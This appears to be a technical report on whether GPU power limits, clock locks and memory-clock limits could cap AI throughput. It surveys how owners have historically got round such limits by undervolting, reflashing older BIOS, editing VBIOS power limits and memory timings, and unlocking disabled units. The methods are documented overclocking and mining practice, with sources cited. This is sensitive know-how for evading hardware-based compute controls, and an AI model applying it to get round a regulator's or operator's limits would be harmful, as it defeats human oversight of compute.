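Ujeniya and colleagues tested 16 H100s and 16 H200s, running each benchmark 50 times per card at every limit. Their compute-bound test, which multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers, used all the power the limit allowed, but its speed varied noticeably from card to card. Results on any single card varied by less than 5%. One H200's memory consistently drew about 10% more power than the other cards' memory, which left less power for arithmetic.

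Performance per watt varied most at limits of 300 W and below. This makes it harder to use a power limit to control speed, because the benchmarks above show that slowing these GPUs by half or more requires a limit in roughly that range. Results varied less between 500 and 700 W, but each 100 W step changed matrix multiplication performance by only about 10%.

The slowdown also depends on the numbers being multiplied. Random data makes transistors switch more often than constant data, and Ujeniya and colleagues saw differences in power draw of up to 100 W from this alone. Under a power limit, the same program on the same card can therefore run at different speeds with different inputs.

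The memory-bound test read and wrote long arrays while doing very little arithmetic. Without a tight power limit, the H100 drew about 350 W at full bandwidth. It still reached full bandwidth with a 200 W limit, because the core clock could fall a long way before it reduced bandwidth. The H200 drew about 550 W without a tight limit and lost bandwidth at limits of 300 W and below.

When limited to 200 W, the H200 still drew about 250 W, even with its core clock at 345 MHz, the lowest setting it supports. The memory clock stayed at its normal speed throughout the tests, so the firmware could not reduce the power draw any further.

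### Decode under a power limit

For decode, the power limit often has nothing to act on. Ma and colleagues measured this on one H200 with five models of about 4 billion parameters each. The models cover four designs for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it:

- Grouped-query attention is the mainstream design, which stores a full key-value cache.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the cache.
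- Gated DeltaNet replaces most attention layers with a running summary of fixed size.
- Mamba2 does the same by a different method.

The fifth model is a control with the same original weights as the compressed-cache model. Ma and colleagues tested five power limits from 280 to 700 W and, separately, five core clocks from 390 to 1,980 MHz. They ran between 1 and 32 conversations at once, with outputs from about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

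In the tabulated runs, which used one conversation and about 1,000 output tokens, the H200 drew between 150 and 215 W at every limit, well below even the 280 W limit. Longer outputs of up to 32,000 tokens raised the draw to 282 W at most, and 32 conversations with short outputs raised it to 292 W. Throughput changed by less than 3% across the range of limits in all these cases.

The limit did take effect when a large batch also produced long outputs. Each step then has to read a large and growing cache for every conversation, and the mainstream attention models drew close to 700 W. A 280 W limit cut their throughput by up to 44%, but Gated DeltaNet kept its speed. With the same model, GPU and limit, the throughput loss can therefore grow from almost nothing to nearly half as more users ask for longer answers.

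The test may understate the effect of power limits in practice, because Ma and colleagues ran the models in "eager" mode, in which the CPU starts each small piece of GPU work separately. For 1,000-token outputs at the default clock, the GPU was busy less than half the time. Serving software can remove most of these idle gaps by recording the sequence of work in advance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this would raise the power draw, and a limit would then take effect sooner.

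In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper slowdown on newer hardware. They split a 27-billion-parameter model across two RTX PRO 6000 cards from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and had it solve mathematics problems one at a time. Each card drew about 420 W when the power limit did not restrict it. The model produced about 48 tokens per second with the limit at 600, 500 or 400 W, but only about 15 at 300 W, a 3.1-fold drop.

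Cutting power by 29%, from 420 W to 300 W, reduced speed by 68%. In the terms used by Colangelo and colleagues, that is a ratio of about 0.4, whereas no training job had a ratio below 1. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to clock throttling. The memory and other parts that do not follow the core clock probably used most of the 300 W, as on the H200 at its lowest limits, and left too little for the cores to keep up with the memory. The limits were 100 W apart, so the drop could begin anywhere between 400 and 300 W.

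The same 300 W limit slowed the cards much less when they served four user requests per second. At that rate, the server used slightly less energy per token at 300 W than at 400 W, so throughput must have fallen by a smaller percentage than power.

### Decode under a clock lock

A clock lock applies even when the GPU draws little power, so it slows compute-bound work more dependably than a power limit does. Ujeniya and colleagues found that matrix multiplication performance was directly proportional to the core clock on both of their GPUs. However, a lock only slows the GPU if it is below the clock the GPU would otherwise have reached, which is often well below the rated maximum. On an H200 with a 600 W limit, Ma and colleagues recorded clocks of only 1.5 to 1.6 GHz during the matrix multiplications in prefill. A lock at 1.6 GHz, 19% below the maximum, would not have slowed this work.

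Locking the clock at 390 MHz would slow that prefill work to about a quarter of its speed. Decode was less affected in some models. With one conversation and about 1,000 output tokens, the compressed-cache model, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 all kept their decode throughput at 390 MHz. The two models with mainstream attention kept theirs down to about 780 MHz but slowed at 390 MHz. Gated DeltaNet stayed within 5% of its full speed at 390 MHz for every batch size and output length in the study.

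The peak-rate formula shows how this is possible. The H200 has the same processor blocks as the H100, so at 390 MHz its peak is:

132 × 4,096 × 390 million = 211 TFLOPS

A model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 8 gigabytes. Decode reads the whole model once per token, so the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second limits one conversation to 600 tokens per second. Each token takes about 8 billion operations, so decode at that speed uses only 4.8 TFLOPS. After losing four-fifths of its arithmetic capacity, the GPU can still deliver 44 times that amount.

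With 32 conversations in a batch, the same calculation gives 154 TFLOPS, or 73% of the reduced peak. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 44 conversations, compared with about 206 at full clock. (This leaves out the key-value cache.)

Real GPUs reach the limit earlier than this. Tensor cores process fixed-size blocks of numbers, and when the GPU serves a single conversation, most of each block is padding, so the H200 executes about eight times as many operations as the model needs. That still fits easily within 211 TFLOPS. In these tests, eager mode also left the GPU idle between pieces of work, so when a lower clock made each piece take longer, the extra time came out of those gaps. Better serving software would remove some of that idle time.

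A very low core clock can slow the memory as well, as the H200's loss of bandwidth at 345 MHz shows. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) points out that the core clock also drives the caches on NVIDIA GPUs.

Other studies report different points at which decode starts to slow. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) models decode at clocks between 200 and 1,400 MHz and finds it compute-bound at 400 MHz and below, and memory-bound at 600 MHz and above. *DualScale* (2026), which adjusts clocks from moment to moment in a serving system, finds only short, intermittent opportunities to run decode at a lower frequency.

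The clock speed needed also depends on output length. When at least 16 conversations each generated 16,000 tokens, the mainstream attention models needed 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full speed, and the compressed-cache model needed 1,185 MHz. Locking the clock at 780 MHz would therefore slow these workloads by more than 5%, but it would barely slow short answers from the same models.

### The mismatch between watts and tokens

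GPUs can draw similar amounts of power while producing very different numbers of tokens. Luo and colleagues measured two GPUs running the same model under two workloads. Solving one problem at a time, the GPUs together drew about 840 W and produced 48 tokens per second. Serving 16 requests per second, they drew 802 W and produced 1,494 tokens per second, 31 times as many, mainly because of batching.

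Limiting a server's electricity supply would be an even less precise control on GPU throughput, because the GPUs used only 55 to 59% of the server's power in the same tests. The rest went to processors, fans and conversion losses.

To halve throughput in the Llama 3 8B inference test, a regulator would need to limit the H200 to about 300 W, which leaves it with 52% of its throughput. The H100 keeps 67% at 300 W and would need a limit of about 245 W, assuming its throughput changes evenly between the measured points. A 280 W limit barely slows the single conversations that Ma and colleagues ran. A limit low enough to halve the speed of those conversations, if the H200 could enforce one, would cut training speed on the same GPU by around three-quarters or more.

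Clock locks have a similar problem, because a lock that halves the speed of prefill and training can leave decode speed unchanged. Ma and colleagues recommend clock locks to operators for this reason. In their tests, a lock saved up to 32% of the energy used in decode with almost no loss of speed.

Operators can also choose which jobs to slow. Colangelo and colleagues simulated clusters of 100 training jobs whose total power had to fall by 30%. One strategy cut every job's power by the same percentage. Another made deeper cuts in the jobs they predicted would lose the least throughput. This recovered about 1,500 tokens per second per job, or 63% of the gap between equal cuts and the best possible allocation. They wanted to help data centres cope with electricity shortages, but an operator under a legal limit on total power could use the same method to keep more throughput than the regulator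 had planned for.

Therefore, neither a power limit nor a core-clock lock reliably caps decode speed. A core-clock lock does cap the rate of arithmetic, but for a small batch that cap can be dozens of times higher than the rate that memory bandwidth allows.

### What a memory-clock limit would add

Decode speed for a single user depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the model's parameters. Halving the H200's memory clock would halve its bandwidth to 2.4 terabytes per second, which would lower the ceiling for the 8-gigabyte model from 600 to 300 tokens per second. Raising the core clock could not make up for the lost bandwidth.

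Few studies have directly tested the effect of lowering the memory clock, because data-centre GPUs offer so few memory clock settings. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* tested parts of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on an RTX 3080 Ti, a consumer card with six memory clocks, and found that only the higher ones gave the best training speed.

*Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) concludes that the memory clock controls more than memory bandwidth on the chip it tested, which is made for running models on small devices. Every workload slowed several-fold at low memory clocks, including a matrix multiplication whose data stayed in the cache and hardly used the main memory. Large data-centre GPUs may not behave the same way.

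The Erlangen tests give a rough idea of how a memory-clock limit would affect data-centre GPUs, because their H100s have the same arithmetic units as the H200 but half the memory bandwidth. At 700 W, the H100 reached 91% of the H200's throughput in Llama 3 8B inference and 89% in training. The comparison is imperfect because the H200's memory uses more of the power budget and its larger capacity allows bigger batches. The results still suggest that a memory-clock limit would only slightly slow a busy server that handles many conversations at once.

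Operators could also respond to slower memory by batching more. If the memory clock is halved, each conversation runs at half speed, but doubling the number of conversations per batch restores total output. This works until the arithmetic units, the memory capacity or the reading of key-value caches becomes the bottleneck. A memory-clock limit is therefore better at capping how fast one AI system generates tokens than how much a data centre produces. Adding a core-clock lock would lower both ceilings in the roofline model, and no workload could exceed the lower of the two.

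Owners of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs mostly cannot limit the memory clock to a useful speed, because the cards that Afzal and colleagues tested have no setting between full speed and an idle speed too slow for real work. Support also varies by model, and NVIDIA's command-line tool can report whether a GPU lets users change its memory clock while it is running, only at the next initialisation, or not at all.

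Another option would be to limit the power of the memory alone. NVIDIA's programming library defines such a limit, but a user called Jingoo reported on the company's developer forum that trying to set it on an H100 returned "not supported" (*nvmlDeviceSetPowerManagementLimit_v2 with NVML_POWER_SCOPE_MEMORY with H100*).

AMD is closer than NVIDIA to offering a usable way to cap decode through the memory clock. Its management tool can set a maximum memory clock on some MI300X models, and the Erlangen tests show that the MI300X already changes its memory clock under different power limits. NVIDIA would probably first have to add intermediate memory speeds to the firmware of its data-centre GPUs.

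## Why does undervolting recover speed under a power limit?

Undervolting means running a chip at a lower voltage than its factory voltage-frequency curve sets for the same clock. The chip then draws less power for the same work, and under a power limit it can use the saved power to run at a higher clock. Most chips tolerate some undervolting because manufacturers add a safety margin to the voltages on the curve.

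### The safety margin

Each clock speed has a minimum voltage, below which the chip's slowest circuits do not finish their work before the next clock pulse. That minimum varies with the program, the temperature and the chip's age, so the factory voltage has to be high enough for the worst combination.

Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues measured the margin on four NVIDIA gaming cards in *Safe Limits on Voltage Reduction Efficiency in GPUs* (2015). They fixed the core clock and lowered the voltage in small steps (12 millivolts on the GTX 680) using MSI Afterburner, a free overclocking program. They considered a voltage safe for a program if the program produced the right output 1,000 times. The table shows how far they could lower the voltage for the most and least demanding of their 57 programs.

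| Card | Margin, most demanding program | Margin, least demanding program |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 480 | 11.5% | 23.3% |
| GTX 580 | 11.6% | 20.3% |
| GTX 680 | 9.2% | 18.3% |
| GTX 780 | 14.0% | 22.5% |

The GTX 680 normally ran at 1.09 V, while the programs needed only 0.89 to 0.99 V. Leng and colleagues attribute the 0.1 V spread between programs to voltage noise. When many stalled circuits restart together, the current surges and the voltage at the transistors briefly dips. Some programs cause deeper dips than others. Temperature mattered less, as heating the chip from 40°C to 70°C raised the minimum voltage by about 0.02 V.

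A data centre that runs the same few programs all day could in principle measure the voltage they need and use more of the margin than a gamer can.

Memory chips also have a voltage margin. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling*, a 2021 study of the type of memory used in data-centre GPUs, measured a margin of 19%. Removing it cut the memory's power by a factor of 1.5. If the owner of an H200 could set the voltage of its memory, which draws up to about 220 W, the same factor would free more than 70 W for arithmetic.

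### Why chips of one model differ

Transistors differ from chip to chip because of manufacturing variation. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that these differences change both the clock a chip can reach and the current it leaks. Leng and colleagues found that the minimum voltage for the same program differed by up to 0.07 V across five GTX 780 cards, so it may be possible to undervolt one card much further than another of the same model.

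A tighter power limit can widen the gap in speed between GPUs of the same model. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, ran the same matrix multiplication on 12 NVIDIA V100 data-centre GPUs. Performance varied by 9% at the standard 300 W limit and by 18% at 150 W. On a larger V100 cluster, the performance of memory-bound programs varied by only about 1%.

Newer GPUs of the same model also vary in speed. *PRISM* (2025) reports that clocks differed by about 500 MHz among A100s running the same test in production clusters. In *GEM*, Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026) served a language model on 128 L40s, and the fastest card delivered 27.7% more throughput than the slowest. Manufacturing, cooling and power management all contribute to such gaps, so undervolting could not close all of them.

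### What fails when the voltage is too low

When the voltage is too low, the first error is often a wrong answer with no warning. Of the 57 programs that Leng and colleagues tested, 37 mainly produced silent errors at first, and the other 20 mainly crashed. The programs that crashed had more branches and function calls, where an error can send the program to an invalid memory address. Lowering the voltage 4 to 5% below the safe minimum usually crashed the whole operating system.

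Reliability falls abruptly as voltage drops. One physics simulation failed in 3% of runs at 10% undervolting and in 90% of runs at 12%. An owner therefore gains little by going below the minimum safe voltage.

Neural networks can tolerate some of these errors. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) held an RTX 3090 at 1,980 MHz and lowered its voltage from 1.031 V to as little as 0.806 V, a 22% cut. They repeated a multiplication a billion times to make the errors visible. Nearly all the wrong bits were in each number's mantissa, which holds its digits, rather than in the exponent, which sets its size. A trained image classifier was almost as accurate at reduced voltage as at normal voltage. The networks were small, so the result may not hold for a long training run on thousands of GPUs.

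In *Decoupling GPGPU voltage-frequency scaling for deep-learning applications*, Mendes, Tomás and Roma (2022) undervolted two AMD cards while training image networks. This saved up to 38% of the energy with no loss of accuracy, and some of the work also ran faster.

### How much speed undervolting recovers

Dynamic power is proportional to V²f. Lowering the voltage from 1.05 V to 0.95 V at the same clock therefore leaves this share of it:

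(0.95 / 1.05)² = 0.82

That is a saving of about 18%. Now suppose the owner lowers the whole voltage-frequency curve by the same proportion and leaves the power limit alone. Under the cube rule, the firmware can raise the clock by this much before it has used up the saving:

new clock / old clock = (1 / 0.82)^(1/3) = 1.07

On the imaginary 700 W board with a 350 W limit, the clock would rise from 75% to 80% of its peak, so compute-bound work would run about 7% faster at the same power limit.

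The gain is larger under a tight limit. At 200 W, that board is already at its voltage floor. If the owner could lower that floor too, the same undervolt would raise the clock by the full 22% (1/0.82), from 32% of its peak to 39%.

Leng and colleagues measured voltage margins from 9.2% to 23.3%, which correspond to speed gains of about 7% to 19% under the cube rule. A regulator who relied on a power limit would have to allow for undervolting to recover roughly this much speed, and the amount would vary from chip to chip.

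Undervolting doesn't make a GPU faster if a clock lock is what limits its speed. A GPU running at a locked 1,200 MHz has the same peak arithmetic rate at 0.95 V as at 1.05 V, but uses less electricity. If a power limit was holding the GPU below 1,200 MHz, undervolting can raise its clock to 1,200 MHz but no further.

### Tests on real cards

Gamers Nexus' *Fixing Vega FE*, a 2017 test of AMD's Vega Frontier Edition, shows how much power undervolting can save at a fixed clock. At factory settings, the card rarely held its advertised 1,600 MHz because it kept reaching its power and thermal limits. With a 50% higher power limit and a faster fan, it held that clock but drew 344 to 370 W through its power cables. Lowering the voltage from 1.2 V to 1.09 V cut the draw to about 283 W at the same clock. The 18 to 24% saving matches or somewhat exceeds the 17% that the V² rule predicts, perhaps because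 the chip also ran cooler and leaked less current.

The undervolted card drew about 15 W more than it did at factory settings and scored 9 to 10% higher in a graphics benchmark. Part of that gain came from the higher power limit. The lowest stable voltage depended on the program, and one game needed 1.12 V.

Overclockers still combine undervolting with power limit adjustments. Tom's Hardware's *Undervolted RX 9070 XT beats RTX 5080* (2025) reports that two of them gained about 10% in one game by doing both on AMD's newer cards.

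Undervolting does not always work when the power limit stays the same. In Tom's Hardware's *Does Undervolting Improve Radeon RX Vega 64's Efficiency?*, manually setting the voltage to 1.0 V made the Vega 64, which has the same chip as the Frontier Edition, less efficient. The manual setting interfered with AMD's firmware, which continually adjusts the voltage using its own sensors. The actual voltage was well above 1.0 V, and the clock speed suffered. With the power limit at its maximum, the same setting gave stable clocks and used much less power than the automatic setting.

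### What Ethereum miners did

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum paid GPU owners for mining. Miners computed hashes, which are fixed-length numbers derived from a block of data, until one of them met a target. Each attempt needed 64 reads of 128 bytes from random places in a data set of several gigabytes. This made the work memory-bound, with a simple ceiling:

hash rate = memory bandwidth / 8,192 bytes

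The formula closely fits the measurements in Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021). An RTX 3070 at its default mining settings had a memory bandwidth of about 435 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 53 million hashes per second (MH/s), and the card reached about 52 MH/s. A higher memory clock raised the limit to 62.5 MH/s, and the card reached 61.3 MH/s.

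The core clock hardly affected mining speed. The RTX 3070 mined as fast at 960 MHz as at 1,900 MHz, but drew far more power at the higher clock. Miners therefore lowered the core clock, core voltage and power limit, and raised the memory clock. Some also edited the memory timings stored in the VBIOS.

| Card | Hash rate (MH/s) | Board power (W) | MH/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti, tuned | 60.6 | 116 | 0.52 |
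| RTX 3080, tuned | 93.9 | 234 | 0.40 |
| RX 6800 XT, factory settings | about 60 | 281 | 0.21 |
| RX 6800 XT, tuned | 64.5 | 186 | 0.35 |

Tom's Hardware cut the RX 6800 XT's core clock from 2,434 to 1,206 MHz and sped up its memory. The card then used a third less power and mined slightly faster.

Miners did this to get more hashes per watt, because their income depended on how many hashes they computed and electricity was a major running cost. Cutting 95 W from the power draw of an RX 6800 XT that runs all year saves about 830 kilowatt-hours, or $83 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A farm of 1,000 such cards would save $83,000 a year, before counting the lower cost of cooling.

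The practice was common enough for general technology sites to teach it. Windows Central's *Best NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Ti GPU settings for crypto mining* told readers to set the power limit to 80%, note the hash rate, and then lower the limit in steps of 5%. Tom's Hardware lowered it to 55% on the RTX 3060 Ti and RTX 3070. A rule that imposed the same limit would not have slowed Ethereum mining on these cards. Decode for a single user is memory-bound, as Ethereum mining was.

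### Attempts to lock undervolting

GPU makers have restricted voltage control but not blocked it entirely. Mendes and colleagues tested only AMD cards because other manufacturers, including NVIDIA, offered few suitable tools for setting voltage and clock independently. Owners of NVIDIA cards can still undervolt by shifting the voltage-frequency curve, as Omidi and colleagues did with the same free program that Leng's team had used a decade earlier. Tools released in 2026 can edit the voltage tables directly.

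Manufacturers have a security reason to lock voltage settings, because an attacker can lower the voltage to cause errors in someone else's computation. *Lightning* (2021) found that software could lower the voltage of NVIDIA GPUs far enough for such an attack. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) concludes that GPU power management lacked safeguards against this attack.

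Intel locked the voltage on many of its CPUs because of a security flaw. In December 2019, researchers disclosed Plundervolt, an attack on SGX, a feature that protects data even from the computer's administrator. An attacker with administrator rights could lower the voltage to cause errors inside the protected area, then use those errors to extract secrets. Intel (2019) rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it with a BIOS update that it says works by "locking voltage to the default settings".

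Laptop makers applied the lock unevenly. Notebookcheck's *Intel and OEMs have killed undervolting* lists Microsoft's Surface Pro 7 and two versions of Dell's XPS 15 among the machines that lost the feature, while Lenovo appeared to have left it available on one ThinkPad. Many owners had relied on undervolting to keep thin laptops cool. In *Intel & OEMs are disabling undervolting. Here's how to re-enable it*, Black describes an XPS 15 whose peak temperature rose from about 87°C to 100°C. Black cleaned the laptop and replaced its thermal paste before discovering that the undervolt had been reset to zero, apparently by a BIOS update that Dell delivered through Windows Update.

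Black and other owners responded by reinstalling an older BIOS and turning off automatic firmware updates. Intel later introduced a narrower lock called Undervolt Protection. The developer of the undervolting program ThrottleStop, unclewebb, explained on the TechPowerUp forum that the lock blocks undervolting once Windows has started but still allows it in the BIOS.

If a machine still accepts older firmware, its owner may be able to undo a voltage lock that came in an update. However, Intel's fix also lets a remote service check the lock. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes how the processor's attestation, a signed report on its firmware and settings, includes whether the voltage interface is disabled. An owner who restores undervolting may still be able to use the machine, but a remote service can detect the change and withhold its data.

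## What did overclockers and miners change when the BIOS was unsigned?

Before GPUs checked VBIOS signatures, owners could rewrite almost every limit in the VBIOS, including power, voltage, clock speeds, fan speeds and memory timings. On some AMD cards they could also enable processor blocks the manufacturer had disabled. Most documented gains were between 4% and 20%. Ethereum miners who both edited the memory timings and raised the memory clock reported gains of up to about 40%.

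Graphics cards originally kept the VBIOS in read-only memory, according to *Guide to Video BIOS flashing* by W1zzard (2004), an editor at the hardware site TechPowerUp. Manufacturers then moved it to a rewritable flash chip so that they could send customers corrected versions, which made it easy to replace. The guide lists what the VBIOS sets at start-up: memory timings, core and memory clocks, power management and fan speed. Anyone who could write to the chip could change all of these.

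The BIOS image contained a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file that reveals accidental damage, but this did not protect against deliberate changes. The miner and blogger nerdralph (2016) altered an image by hand in *Advanced Tonga BIOS editing*, and a free editing program recalculated the checksum on saving. AMD's flashing program also compared the image's identity with the card's, but it had an option to skip that check.

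### Editors for NVIDIA cards

NiBiTor was a popular free editor for NVIDIA cards in the 2000s. Coles, in *Overclocking the GeForce 8800 Series*, used it on an 8800 GTS, a gaming card from 2006. Coles first used another free program to find the highest stable speeds. The core could reach 618 MHz with the memory at its factory speed, and the memory could reach 1,060 MHz with the core at its factory speed, but the best stable combination was 600 MHz for the core and 1,030 MHz for the memory. Writing those values into the VBIOS made them permanent, so the card no longer needed overclocking software. The process took about an hour and raised the core clock by 4% and the memory clock by 14%.

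In *Overclocking, Fan speed editing by modifying GeForce 8 BIOSes*, one 8800 GT owner used NiBiTor to change the temperatures at which the fan sped up, rather than to gain speed. *El GT200 NiBiTor voltage guide* covers voltage changes on the GeForce 200 series. By version 6.02, NiBiTor could also change memory timings, according to the developer's statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Editor (NiBiTor) v6.02 Released* (2011).

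Starting with the GeForce 600 series, code-named Kepler, NVIDIA's gaming cards raised their own clocks automatically until they reached a limit. New BIOS editors followed, and one let users change clocks, voltages, boost limits, fan speeds and the power limit, according to TechPowerUp's *Kepler BIOS Tweaker* (2015). TechPowerUp's *Maxwell II BIOS Tweaker* (2015) lists the same settings for the GeForce 900 series. The power limit mattered most on these cards. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023), a higher limit lets the GPU spend more of its time at its boost clock.

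Owners who wanted more power than the driver allowed edited the range of power limits in the VBIOS. In February 2014, miners found that the new GTX 750 Ti quickly reached its power limit, which they could lower in the driver but not raise. Crypto Mining Blog's *How to Increase the GeForce GTX 750 Ti Power Target Limit* (2014) reports that the VBIOS set the limit at 38.5 W, although NVIDIA advertised the card as a 60 W product. Editing the VBIOS to raise the limit to 60 W would have allowed 56% more power.

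A member of the forum run by EVGA, a card maker, shared a modified BIOS for its GTX 970 that raised the default power limit to 220 W to stop the card slowing down. According to the post, in *Modded BIOS to fix 970 FTW severe throttling issues w/ link*, this number was chosen to stay within what the motherboard slot and two power cables could supply, which was 225 W in total if each provided only 75 W.

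Raising the limits made these cards only slightly faster. One tool for the GeForce 600 series raised the power limit to 150% and the maximum boost voltage to 1.2125 V. A user in *Working BIOS voltage unlocker for Kepler cards* saw the highest stable clock rise from about 1,300 to 1,359 MHz, or roughly 5%. In *Extract and Flash GTX 970 and 980 Firmware*, Zoson offered ready-made BIOS images and told readers to expect a gain of two to four clock steps, around 25 to 50 MHz on those cards. Zoson also warned that the images could not override limits in a card's voltage regulator. Removing a limit gained little because factory clocks were already close to what the silicon could do. A government regulator would set a limit far below that point, so removing it would gain much more.

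### Parts that only the VBIOS had disabled

Chip makers can permanently disable processor blocks with fuses or a laser cut. But in several cheaper models from AMD and ATI (which AMD bought in 2006), only the VBIOS kept the extra blocks off.

ATI's X800 Pro of 2004 had 12 working pipelines, the units that then drew pixels, while the more expensive X800 XT PE had 16. A laser cut disabled the other four on most Pro cards, but not on the VIVO version, which could also record video. W1zzard (2004), in *X800/X850 Pro VIVO to XT PE Bios Mod*, found that flashing the XT PE's VBIOS onto a VIVO card still did not activate them, because ATI's flashing program preserved certain settings from the old VBIOS. A modified flashing program overwrote those settings and activated all 16 pipelines. Owners could reverse the change, and W1zzard says nobody could detect it afterwards.

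The best-documented case is the Radeon HD 6950, which had the same chip as the HD 6970. According to TechSpot's *Radeon HD 6950 can be hacked into a 6970 with BIOS flash*, the HD 6950 cost $300, while the HD 6970 cost $370 and was 10 to 16% faster. W1zzard (2010), in *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod*, reports that flashing the HD 6970's BIOS onto the HD 6950 activated all 1,536 arithmetic units, and that the card matched a real HD 6970 when run at the same clocks. Most of the gain came from the clocks. When Legit Reviews tested the extra units on their own in *Unlocking The AMD Radeon HD 6950 to 6970*, some benchmarks barely changed.

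The flash replaced the whole VBIOS but left the power limit in place. In a stress test, the converted card reached that limit earlier than a real HD 6970 and slowed down, drawing 202 W. W1zzard then used the slider in AMD's driver to raise the limit by 20%, and the card drew 252 W, 27 W more than its specification allowed.

W1zzard also collected owners' results for 696 cards. After the flash, 672 worked properly, 23 produced drawing errors and one would not unlock. The owners volunteered their results, so the sample is not random, and the table has no column for cards that died. Still, the 97% success rate suggests that AMD had disabled working parts to create a cheaper product, and that few of these chips were defective.

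The RX 460 of 2016 shipped with 896 of its 1,024 arithmetic units active. Flashing an edited BIOS image activated the rest and made the card about 10% faster for 4 W more peak power, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD's RX 460 Unlocked* (2016). Legit Reviews' *AMD Radeon RX 460 BIOS Update Unlocks 1024 Stream Processors* reports gains of 7 to 9% and successful unlocks on all six cards in the original tests. AMD's newest driver at the time checked the VBIOS against a hash and loaded only a basic display driver when the check failed. TechPowerUp avoided the check by going back to the previous driver, and the edited card worked normally.

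Flashing could not re-enable blocks that AMD had disabled in hardware. A reader of nerdralph's blog tried flashing the R9 380 and the larger R9 380X with each other's images. The 380's image reduced the number of active units on the 380X, but the 380X's image did not add any to the 380. TechSpot describes limited success on several other cards from that period, including the R9 Fury, because AMD had laser-cut some blocks and others were faulty. The VBIOS would therefore be a poor place to store a legal limit on the number of working blocks.

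### Why tighter timings made mining faster

Graphics memory stores data in rows. To read from one, the memory controller opens the row, waits, transfers the data and closes the row. The memory timings set the length of these waits in clock cycles. A program that reads long stretches of data opens few rows, so the waits barely slow it down. Ethereum mining reads small pieces of data from random places, so it opens a new row for almost every read.

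nerdralph (2017) worked out what one of these timings can cost. Suppose the memory can open at most one row every five cycles. A 32-byte read occupies the connection for two cycles, so random reads of that size can use only 2/5, or 40%, of the memory's maximum speed. Shortening the gap to four cycles raises this to 50%. Mining speeds on real cards showed nerdralph that the gap between rows in different parts of the memory could be no more than four.

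The VBIOS holds a separate set of memory timings, which miners called a strap, for each range of memory clocks. Memory cells need the same time in nanoseconds at any clock, so the straps for higher clocks contain more cycles. Miners copied the strap for a lower clock into the slots for higher ones. A wait of 60 cycles, for example, lasts 40 nanoseconds at 1,500 MHz but only about 34 at 1,750 MHz. The memory ran with shorter waits than its maker had specified, and whether it still worked depended on the individual chips.

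With an unedited VBIOS, a higher memory clock could make mining slower. Tom's Hardware's *Which GPU Is Best for Mining Ethereum?* tested an RX 470, a card from AMD's Polaris family (the RX 400 and 500 series). The hash rate rose with the memory clock until 1,775 MHz, then fell when the card switched to memory timings with much longer waits. An edited VBIOS kept the short waits and eliminated the drop.

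The effect on Polaris cards was large because their factory timings left much of their bandwidth unused. At a memory clock of 2,000 MHz, an RX 480 can move 256 gigabytes per second, enough for about 31 million hashes per second (MH/s). According to *Flashing AMD RX 470/480/570/580 BIOS* (2019), a guide from the mining company Kryptex, Polaris cards mined at 22 to 24 MH/s with factory settings and at up to about 31 MH/s after changes to the memory clock and timings. NVIDIA's RTX 3070, by contrast, was within 2% of the hash rate its bandwidth allows without any such edit.

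| Card | Before (MH/s) | After (MH/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R9 380, nerdralph's test | just under 21 | just over 23 | about 10% |
| R9 380, a reader using nerdralph's image | 19.8 | 22.8 | 15% |
| Asus Strix RX 470, tflux99 | 20 | 23.5 | 18% |
| RX 470 to RX 580, Kryptex | 22–24 | up to 31 | about 30–40% |

Most of these figures combine tighter timings with a higher memory clock. In nerdralph's test, with factory timings, the R9 380 (older than Polaris) mined more slowly at 1,600 MHz than at 1,500 MHz. With the 1,500 MHz timings copied to the higher clocks, it reached about 22.5 MH/s at 1,625 MHz. Tighter timings from another company's card raised this to just over 23 MH/s at the same clock. The voltage was also lower, and power consumption hardly changed.

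Results varied widely between cards with the same GPU. The miner tflux99, in *who can help asus strix gaming 4 gb rx470 low hashrate*, made the same edit on two RX 470s. The Asus card reached 23.5 MH/s and froze at a memory clock of 1,750 MHz, while the Sapphire card reached 28 to 29 MH/s. The make of the memory chips explained some of the differences. Unlike the miners, Tom's Hardware found that BIOS edits improved its Radeon cards only slightly, with a small rise in power.

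Other limits began to matter once the memory was faster. One RX 480 with an edited BIOS reached its power limit at memory clocks above 2,100 MHz and slowed down until Tom's Hardware raised the limit in AMD's driver. According to nerdralph, the GPU's cache on the R9 380 and Polaris cards cannot keep up with the memory if the core clock is less than half the memory clock. Mining worked best with the core clock at 55 to 56% of the memory clock, or about 900 MHz for memory at 1,625 MHz. Locking the core clock below that level would have slowed mining, even though mining is memory-bound.

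### From one edited file to a whole farm

Owners could use modified memory timings without understanding them, because nerdralph published ready-made BIOS images for the R9 380 on a file-sharing service. These included one that worked with two makes of memory and two that also lowered the voltage. About a dozen readers asked whether one of the files would work on their card. Another reader, a psychology student who had already edited the BIOS on several GPUs, asked how to recover a card after a failed flash.

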